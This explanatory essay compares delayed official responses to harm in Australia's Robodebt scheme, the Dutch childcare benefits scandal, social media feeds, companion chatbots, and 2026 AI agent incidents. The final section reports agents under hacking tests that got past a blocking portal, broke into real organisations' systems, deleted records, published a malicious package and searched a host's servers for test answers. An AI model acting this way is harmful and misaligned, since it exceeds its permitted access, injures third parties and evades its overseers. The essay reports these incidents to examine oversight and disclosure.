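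The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017) reports that its inquiry into Robodebt found poor communication, planning and testing. The Ombudsman gave substantial weight to an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was legal. Both departments under investigation then cited the report to defend the scheme. The inquiry had made Robodebt look safer because the Ombudsman had to rely on those departments for evidence.

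Meanwhile, people who challenged their debts were winning. From 2016, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside several debts that involved averaging. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data were not enough evidence of a debt. He made four similar rulings that year.

These decisions settled individual cases, and the tribunal did not publish benefit rulings at this first level. An appeal by either department would have made the issue public. Human Services did not appeal and kept averaging, according to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department's manager of appeals later told investigators that relying on tax data had been a "flawed assumption", the Goulburn Post reported.

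Losing appeals also cost the government little, because even if it lost every one, it could still collect from the people who did not appeal. The average Robodebt was about A$4,100, so cancelling a thousand would have cost about A$4 million, or 0.2% of all the money the scheme wrongly claimed.

Most of the people affected by Robodebt could have been spared if the scheme had ended in early 2017. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the version that began then included more than 681,000 reviews, and that most people were targeted after that point.

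### How Robodebt ended

Carney made his objections public in an article in April 2018. That August the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging alone could not support a debt. The department never asked for a final version, which let officials treat the question as unsettled.

Federal Court cases finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. Human Services cancelled Masterton's debt, which left the court with little to decide in her case. Amato's case went on, partly because the department had taken her tax refund. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone and agreed to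 a court order declaring Amato's debt invalid.

In a class action that began the same month, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged income. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judge, Murphy (2021), found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. In 2020 the government announced that it would cancel the debts and repay the money, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologized that June. It had repaid A$723.1 million by the end of March 2021, according to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*.

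Murphy approved the A$112 million settlement in 2021. In June 2026 another judge, Beach (2026), approved up to A$475 million more in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, after documents emerged that the claimants had not seen in 2021. People who repaid a false debt can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, or apply for an individual assessment. The fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the assessed ones by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

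### When officials knew

In 2021 Murphy thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry set up by a new government, then released thousands of internal documents. It concluded that officials had misled Cabinet in 2015 and the Ombudsman in 2017, and that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. Beach likewise thought the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, if not already in March 2015.

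The National Anti-Corruption Commission took a narrower view of personal blame in 2026, finding serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during work on the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission referred neither to prosecutors because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison, whom the royal commission had criticized for letting Cabinet be misled. AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reports that Morrison blamed department officials and argued that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice.

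While the scheme was running, the government defended it by saying that averaging was a long-standing practice, that officials used it only as a last resort, and that recipients could correct the figures. Averaging did have a long history, but it had rarely been the only evidence of a debt, and giving recipients a chance to correct a debt did not make the debt lawful.

According to the documents, Social Services knew of a serious legal doubt in November 2014, and managers at Human Services knew in January 2015 that Social Services thought new legislation was necessary. After the tribunal's ruling in March 2017, Human Services had no good excuse for failing to get independent advice.

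### The Dutch recovery law

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal began with a harsh law. From 2005 the tax office paid parents much of their childcare costs in advance and checked the claims later. Parents had to pay the rest themselves and keep proof. If they could not account for part of the cost, the tax office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and a parent can prove payments of only €11,500. A proportional rule would reclaim about €417, because about 4% of the costs are unproven. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay the full €10,000. Over several years, a family could end up owing tens of thousands of euros. The tax office also refused normal repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, sometimes with very little evidence.

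Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. The government's main explanation was therefore that the law left the tax office no choice. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the law allowed proportional reductions. Parliament had not changed the law, so officials had had more freedom than they claimed, though it is hard to blame them alone for following the highest court.

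### What the risk model added

In 2013 it emerged that gangs had claimed Dutch benefits for Bulgarians who did not live in the Netherlands, and politicians from most parties demanded a crackdown. That year the tax office introduced a risk classification model for benefit claims. Unlike Robodebt, the model used machine learning and was trained on past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking.

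The model the Dutch tax office used to score benefit applicants took into account whether they were Dutch citizens. The office said citizenship was relevant because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. The Dutch Data Protection Authority rejected this argument in July 2020 because the office could have checked residence status without scoring people on nationality. It ruled the practice unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the office €2.75 million. Amnesty International argued in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model could also reinforce its own bias, since checking one group more often finds more of that group's mistakes, which the model then learns from.

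The model affected which parents were checked, and the recovery law determined how much they had to repay for a mistake. A Dutch citizen whom the model never flagged could still lose a year's benefit over one missing receipt, and parents had been losing benefits this way before the model existed. If recovery had been proportional, a biased model would still have discriminated, but it would have ruined far fewer families. The tax office stopped using nationality in the model in 2018, but this did not help parents already in debt.

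Fraud investigators also discriminated. When they suspected some Ghanaian applicants, they asked for a list of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who received the benefit. In the best-known case, a team stopped payments in 2014 to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency near Eindhoven, because they used that agency. Investigators had chosen to target the agency themselves, so removing the model would not have protected these parents.

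### Warnings, resignation and compensation

The Eindhoven case also produced the clearest internal warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in October 2020. The National Ombudsman investigated the same case, reached a similar conclusion in August 2017 and also recommended compensation. The tax office apologized for delays but did not compensate the parents.

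Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published internal documents. When parents obtained their files in December 2019, many pages were almost entirely blacked out. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee said that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax office, but also parliament, which had passed the law, and the courts, which had upheld it.

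Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte accepted that the state had treated innocent people as criminals and ruined lives. But an election was already due in March, his ministers stayed on as caretakers, and he led the next government.

Compensation has been slow. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, expecting about 26,000 of them. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied, and officials had accepted more than 40,000. Parents with larger losses needed a separate assessment, which often took years. Palmen became the state secretary in charge of compensation in December 2024. Under the timetable set in 2025, the work was due to finish by the end of 2027.

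### Delay where the regulator is the wrongdoer

In both scandals, the harm was a debt the state had no right to collect, so the table counts repayment or compensation as the fall in harm. Robodebt has two rows because the tribunal recognized the problem before the Federal Court did.

| Harm | Early warning | Established cause | First binding rule | Fall in harm | Recognition, decision and effect delays |
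|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, by the court's date | 2014, internal advice | 2019, Federal Court | 2019, same court order | 2021, most money repaid | 5, 0 and 2 years |
| Robodebt, by the tribunal's date | 2014, internal advice | 2017, tribunal ruling | 2019, Federal Court order | 2021, most money repaid | 3, 2 and 2 years |
| Dutch benefit recovery | 2017, internal memo | 2019, Council of State | 2019, same ruling | 2021, first €30,000 payments | 2, 0 and 2 years |

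The decision delays of zero are misleading. They are zero because a court found the practice unlawful and told the government to stop in the same ruling, but the Australian government had avoided such a ruling for years. The Dutch recognition delay is also too short for the problem as a whole, because Palmen's memo concerned one group of families, while the compensation scheme covers benefits going back to 2005.

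In both countries, errors were hard to see because the burden of proof fell on the recipients. Australians had to show that Robodebt's income averaging was wrong, and Dutch parents had to document every payment. Many people could not find the documents, did not understand the letters, or assumed that the government must be right. When they paid, their cases looked like successful recoveries, so their losses appeared in official figures as savings. A private company can also hide evidence that its product injures people, as Ethyl did with lead, but it usually can't take money from their tax refunds or require them to prove that they are not at fault.

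Appeals did not stop the harm in either country. In Australia people won, but the rulings were not made public and the department ignored them. Dutch parents mostly lost, and each ruling against them made the next appeal harder. In both countries, an appeal usually concerned one person's debt, so judges had difficulty seeing a pattern across thousands of cases. The Australian class action dealt with all the debts together, but it began only in the month the government gave up income averaging.

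The ombudsmen could investigate but could not order either government to stop. Australia's royal commission recommended an independent body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted departments to publish the rules and algorithms they use so that outside experts could test them. The government accepted all the commission's numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

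## Recommendation feeds, chatbots and young users

Payslips or receipts could show that a demand in the benefit scandals was wrong, but no document can show that a social media feed made a teenager depressed, because depression has many causes and a heavy user scrolls past thousands of posts a week. Researchers still disagree about whether feeds have damaged the mental health of adolescents as a group. Chatbots have raised similar fears, but their conversations leave a transcript, so a bereaved family can point to specific messages and dates. Lawmakers also responded to chatbots much sooner than to feeds. Comparing feeds with chatbots gives a rough test of whether institutions respond faster to harm they can trace.

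### How a feed chooses what to show

Early social networks mostly showed friends' posts in the order they appeared. The large platforms now rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as liking a video, commenting on it or watching it to the end. Software gathers a pool of candidate posts, many of them from strangers. A machine-learning model trained on past behavior estimates how likely this particular user is to take each action. The platform then combines the estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. In December 2021 the *New York Times* published a simplified formula from an internal TikTok document:

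Score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is the probability of an action, E(playtime) is the predicted watch time, and each V is the value TikTok assigns to that action. In an invented example, a like is worth 1 point, a comment 2, each second of watching 0.05 and starting the video 0.5. The user is a 14-year-old girl who worries about her weight.

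| Video | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected seconds | P(play) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football clip | 20% | 2% | 10 | 90% | 1.19 |
| Extreme diet | 5% | 4% | 30 | 90% | 2.08 |

A recommendation feed can rank a diet video above a football clip that a young user is four times as likely to like, because she will probably watch the diet video for longer. If she does, the model raises its estimates for similar videos and the feed shows her more of them. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and the ranking formula does not include how she feels afterwards.

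Feeds steer distressed teenagers towards distressing material, and they might also harm teenagers by inviting comparison with edited pictures of other people or by keeping them awake. Autoplay and endless scrolling remove natural stopping points. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that the risk depends more on how vulnerable young people are, what they see and whether their use is compulsive than on how many hours they spend on screens. If so, a study of the average user may find little harm even where some users suffer badly.

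### Meta's internal research

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social networks, though the evidence was thin. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal slides showing that Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that autumn, had also been studying how Instagram affected teenagers. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had supplied the slides. One of them read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

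The slide overstated the finding. Among girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32% said that Instagram made this worse, 22% said that it helped, and the rest noticed no difference. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The survey could not establish whether Instagram helped or harmed them, because people are poor judges of what causes their moods, but it did give the company good reason to investigate further.

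In a 2020 pilot for a Meta experiment, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings unsealed in November 2025. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. It says the method was flawed because participants who had heard that Facebook was bad for them might have expected to feel better without it. The objection is fair, but it also applies to most published experiments on the subject. Like the lead and asbestos companies, Meta could keep its own evidence private, but outside researchers were free to run similar experiments and did.

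### The dispute over population-level harm

In a federal survey, the share of American adolescents who had experienced a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8.2% in 2011 to 15.7% in 2019. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise, since teenagers adopted them in those years and several other countries saw similar increases. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that most of the evidence is correlational and that young people who are already struggling may turn to social media more.

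Surveys mostly find a weak link between adolescents' use of digital technology and their well-being. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed data on 355,358 adolescents and found that this use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected that the analysis combined television with social media and boys with girls. When they looked at girls' use of social media separately, they found correlations approaching 0.2, or about 4% of the variation. Neither result shows whether technology use affects well-being or the reverse.

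Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) made a better comparison, between students whose colleges already had Facebook and students whose colleges were still waiting for it. They could do this because Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This is strong evidence that a social network can do harm, but the students were older than most of the teenagers in the current debate, and Facebook did not yet rank posts by engagement.

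Experiments ask some people to cut down on social media and compare them with others who don't. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants. Cutting down reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.41. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 analysis of 27 experiments found an average effect of about 0.09, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had included very short experiments, in which people who quit may feel worse at first. By far the largest experiment, which academics ran with Meta before the 2020 US election, had about 35,000 adult participants. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved their emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by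 0.04.

As with lead's effect on IQ, small average effects could matter across a country. Suppose that depression scores follow a normal distribution, that 8.2% of adolescents are above the threshold, and that feeds worsen everyone's score by the same amount. A shift of 0.085 standard deviations would raise the share to 9.6%, and a shift of 0.25 would raise it to 12.7%. Social media would then account for about a fifth to three-fifths of the increase up to 2019. The calculation assumes that effects found mostly in adults apply to adolescents, which nobody has shown.

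The experiments may also miss harm that works through groups. A teenager who quits alone is cut off from friends who stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave it.

In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also notes that reviews of reviews find only small associations. The later experiments make a small average harm more likely than none. The effect of using feeds for years from childhood is still largely unmeasured.

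### Advisories and age limits

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory saying that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. This put the burden of proof on the companies, as Joseph Aub had wanted for leaded petrol in 1925. In June 2024 Murthy asked Congress to require warning labels, but neither the advisory nor the request obliged companies to do anything.

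Binding rules came from elsewhere. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to protect children from harmful content. Australia went further and set a minimum age of 16 for holding accounts. Its parliament passed the law, which does not penalise children or parents, on 29 November 2024. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to enforce the limit.

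The editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) links the law to a government-commissioned study in which 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media and about 70% had seen harmful content. Those figures describe exposure and do not show that closing accounts would improve anyone's mental health.

The first results are modest. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) follows 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the law took effect to about three months after.

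| Measure | Before | At three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that most of their peers use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The most common reason children gave for still having an account, at 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. In a separate study of 408 adolescents, described in the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026), about 86% of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the past week.

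Social Media Today reports that, by official count, platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first three months. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these must have been duplicate or disused accounts.

The commissioner's survey found little change in children's well-being, but it was far too weak a test to show that feeds are harmless. If losing an account improved a child's mood by 0.25 standard deviations, a net fall of 10 percentage points in the share of children with accounts would raise the average by only about 0.025. The smallest change in average scores that the commissioner reported as statistically significant was 0.09. The drop in the share of children who think most of their peers use social media may matter more in the long run, if young people stay on these platforms mainly because their friends do.

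To enforce the law, Australia has doubled the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million, and in October 2026 the communications minister, Anika Wells, expected the regulator to take five platforms to court, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. Meta says it has blocked 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts of under-16s since the law took effect, according to Reuters' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. Reddit has challenged the law in the country's highest court.

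Other governments are acting before the outcome of Australia's ban is known. Britain plans a ban in 2027, and France, Malaysia, Indonesia and Greece are pursuing similar laws, according to The Conversation's *Is Australia’s social media ban for under 16s working?* (2026).

### The American trials

In the United States, the pressure came mainly from courts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs challenged the design of the products instead. When the New Mexico Department of Justice sued Meta in December 2023, it deliberately avoided suing the company as a publisher. Several of these cases reached judgment or settlement in 2026.

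| Date in 2026 | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico v. Meta, jury | $375 million for breaking the state's consumer law |
| 25 March | K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles jury | $6 million for negligence, 70% of it from Meta |
| 6 August | New Mexico v. Meta, judge | $567 million to address a public nuisance |
| 26 August | State attorneys general v. Meta | Settlement worth up to $18 billion |
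| By 2 November | Second Los Angeles trial | All four companies settle before opening statements |

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay, notifications and recommendations for her depression and body dysmorphia, an obsessive worry about appearance. They also showed the jury internal Meta documents, one of which read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens" (Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). The jury found that Meta and YouTube knew their design was dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026).

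Both companies dispute the verdict. Their lawyers questioned whether "social media addiction" is a valid scientific concept and attributed K.G.M.'s difficulties to alleged mistreatment at home, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). In KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), Meta argues that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app, and Google says YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

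The Los Angeles jury decided, by the civil standard of proof, what had harmed one woman. In a broader ruling in New Mexico, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that the state was in a teen mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing cause", according to Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. The state did not have to trace each child's illness to the platforms. American states had avoided the same difficulty with tobacco in the 1990s by suing for the cost of treating smokers as a group, according to the essay *Regulation Works*.

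Biedscheid still declined to ban endless scrolling and autoplay. He reasoned that the whole industry uses these features, so any change should come from legislators or regulators, and that an order against Meta alone would put it at an unfair disadvantage. He did limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, but set no deadline for introducing the limit, and Meta plans to appeal.

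*Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* estimates that limiting social media to three hours a day (about 90 hours a month) in the English city of Bradford would require more than half of adolescents aged 12 to 15 to cut down, and might prevent up to 13 cases of serious anxiety or depression symptoms per school. The estimate of prevented cases assumes that social media use causes these symptoms.

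The two awards against Meta in New Mexico total $942 million, under 2% of its 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The August settlement with nearly every state and territory is much larger and also requires changes to Instagram and Facebook for teenagers, although $5 billion of it depends on similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Settling also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of court, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out.

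### Late for some users, early for the population

Whether the response was late depends on the harm. It was late for some vulnerable teenagers, because evidence that feeds could endanger them was available years before most governments acted. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017. In the six months before her death she had saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram, 2,100 of which were about depression, self-harm or suicide. In September 2022 a coroner found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. Britain passed its Online Safety Act a year later, but the main duties to protect children took effect only in July 2025.

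A broader claim is that feeds have worsened the mental health of a whole generation. The National Academies rejected it as unproven in 2023, and Australia legislated the following year. Australia's minimum age applies to every child under 16, so the law relies mainly on this claim and is a precautionary measure. If the New Mexico ruling of 2026 counts as establishing the cause, the decision delay for Australia's law was minus two years. If the standard is a scientific assessment, the cause is still not established.

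### Lawsuits over chatbots

A *companion chatbot* is a program designed for ongoing personal conversation, often in the role of a friend or a fictional character. Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers, offers many such characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company in one of the first lawsuits over a death linked to a chatbot. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of heavy use of its chatbots. She alleged that the product had fostered an intense emotional dependence in him and had not directed him to help. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders.

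Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia sued. In court it argued that the constitutional right to free speech covered its chatbots' output, while Google denied designing or managing the product. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. That November Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

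General-purpose chatbots can become confidants too. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, that August. In their complaint, they cited 377 of his messages that OpenAI's own moderation system had flagged for self-harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls in September.

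OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says Raine broke its terms of use, had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, and had described reaching out to people who ignored him. OpenAI also argues that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. Outsiders can't check this because the logs OpenAI filed are under seal.

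Even a complete transcript would not show what would have happened without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Some of them would be at risk whatever the chatbot wrote, and some may have found help through it, but those conversations seldom reach a court. Establishing whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides is as hard as establishing the effect of feeds on depression.

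### The first chatbot rules

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested and monitored their companion chatbots for harm to children. Raine's father and Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee the same month.

The states moved faster than Congress. New York's law on companion chatbots, adopted in May 2025, took effect that November. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a broader one, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for handling expressions of suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. For users they know to be minors, operators must also take steps to block sexually explicit images and give reminders at least every three hours that the user is talking to a machine and should take a break.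 The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue.

Nobody has yet measured a fall in harm, and families continue to sue. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy in April 2026. His parents allege that he raised the subject of suicide with ChatGPT 23 days before his death and that the company alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has tested these claims, but the conversations they describe took place after OpenAI introduced its new safeguards.

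### Did the transcripts shorten the delay?

Chatbot rules came much sooner after the first warnings, although the size of the difference depends on the dates chosen.

| Technology | Early warning | Established cause | First binding rule | From warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | 2011, American pediatricians | 2026, New Mexico court | 2022, EU law; 2024, Australian minimum age | 11 or 13 years |
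| Companion chatbots | 2023, Italian regulator | None | 2023, Italian order; 2025, New York law | 0 or 2 years |

The pediatricians' 2011 warning was vague and concerned social networks in general. If the delay is counted from the 2021 leak of Meta's research instead, Australia took only three years to legislate, not much longer than New York took with chatbots.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. No family had yet sued a chatbot company over a teenager's death, so the order also shows that a government could act without waiting for a victim.

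A named victim was not enough to produce a quick result either. American families began suing social media companies over harm to individual teenagers in early 2022, and the first verdict came four years later. Molly Russell's inquest alone took almost five years, despite a detailed record of what she had seen. By contrast, Garcia's case settled 15 months after it was filed.

The transcripts probably explain part of that difference. They let parents make specific, dated allegations that a company had to answer, whereas a family suing over a feed must argue about the combined effect of thousands of posts. They also made the danger easy for legislators to understand. The law was different too, because Section 230 gives platforms a defense when a feed shows what other people have posted, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product.

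Chatbots also arrived after a decade of argument about social media. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm set up to sue the platforms, represented Garcia and now represents the Lebanese family. The firm could reuse the argument that a product's design was defective. Lawmakers who regretted their slowness over social media wanted to act early on chatbots. A comparison of only two technologies cannot separate the effect of the experience with social media from the effect of the transcripts.

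The first chatbot laws were also much easier to pass than a minimum age for social media, because they mostly required notices and safety procedures. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose other dangers. He said the bill could amount to a total ban.

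## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the response so far

An *AI agent* is a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running code or using websites. Like chatbots, agents leave detailed records, but the company testing them usually holds those records. In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing broke into other organizations' computer systems, and several victims learned of the break-ins only when the developer told them.

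Many of these tests measured hacking skill. The developer gives the model a practice target and switches off some safeguards, so the results show what the model can do. Such a test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

### What happened and who knew

On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent gathering figures on public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal had blocked the agent, which "didn't accept no for an answer". The agent viewed internal file names and unpublished aggregate statistics, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This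 situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The portal held no individual medical or bank records.

OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, and said it had spent the intervening month checking the facts. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. HeadTopics reports that three Australian government websites were involved, while TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports at least four.

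The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, did more damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents working on separate hacking tests shared their discoveries and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers. According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

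Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably the attackers and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public a day later.

That announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reported three break-ins, the earliest in April:

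- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. A fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September adds that the model deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
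- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, dating from January, that it had missed in its first search. Google and Meta also disclosed cases. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language news report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed its case within weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

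Government testers also had trouble controlling agents. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents open internet access in its hacking tests. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, including creating fake identities (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*). The institute identified no real-world harm.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases have enough dates to calculate how long discovery and notification took.

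| Incident | Break-in | Developer knew | Victim told | Break-in to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | About 7 months | Under 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Up to 3–4 months | 3 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 54 days | 30 days |
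| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Same day |

Albanese complained about the 30 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach, but OpenAI had taken even longer to discover it. Australia's systems had not detected the breach, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed theirs. A rule requiring developers to report quickly would therefore shorten only part of the delay unless it also required them to check their records.

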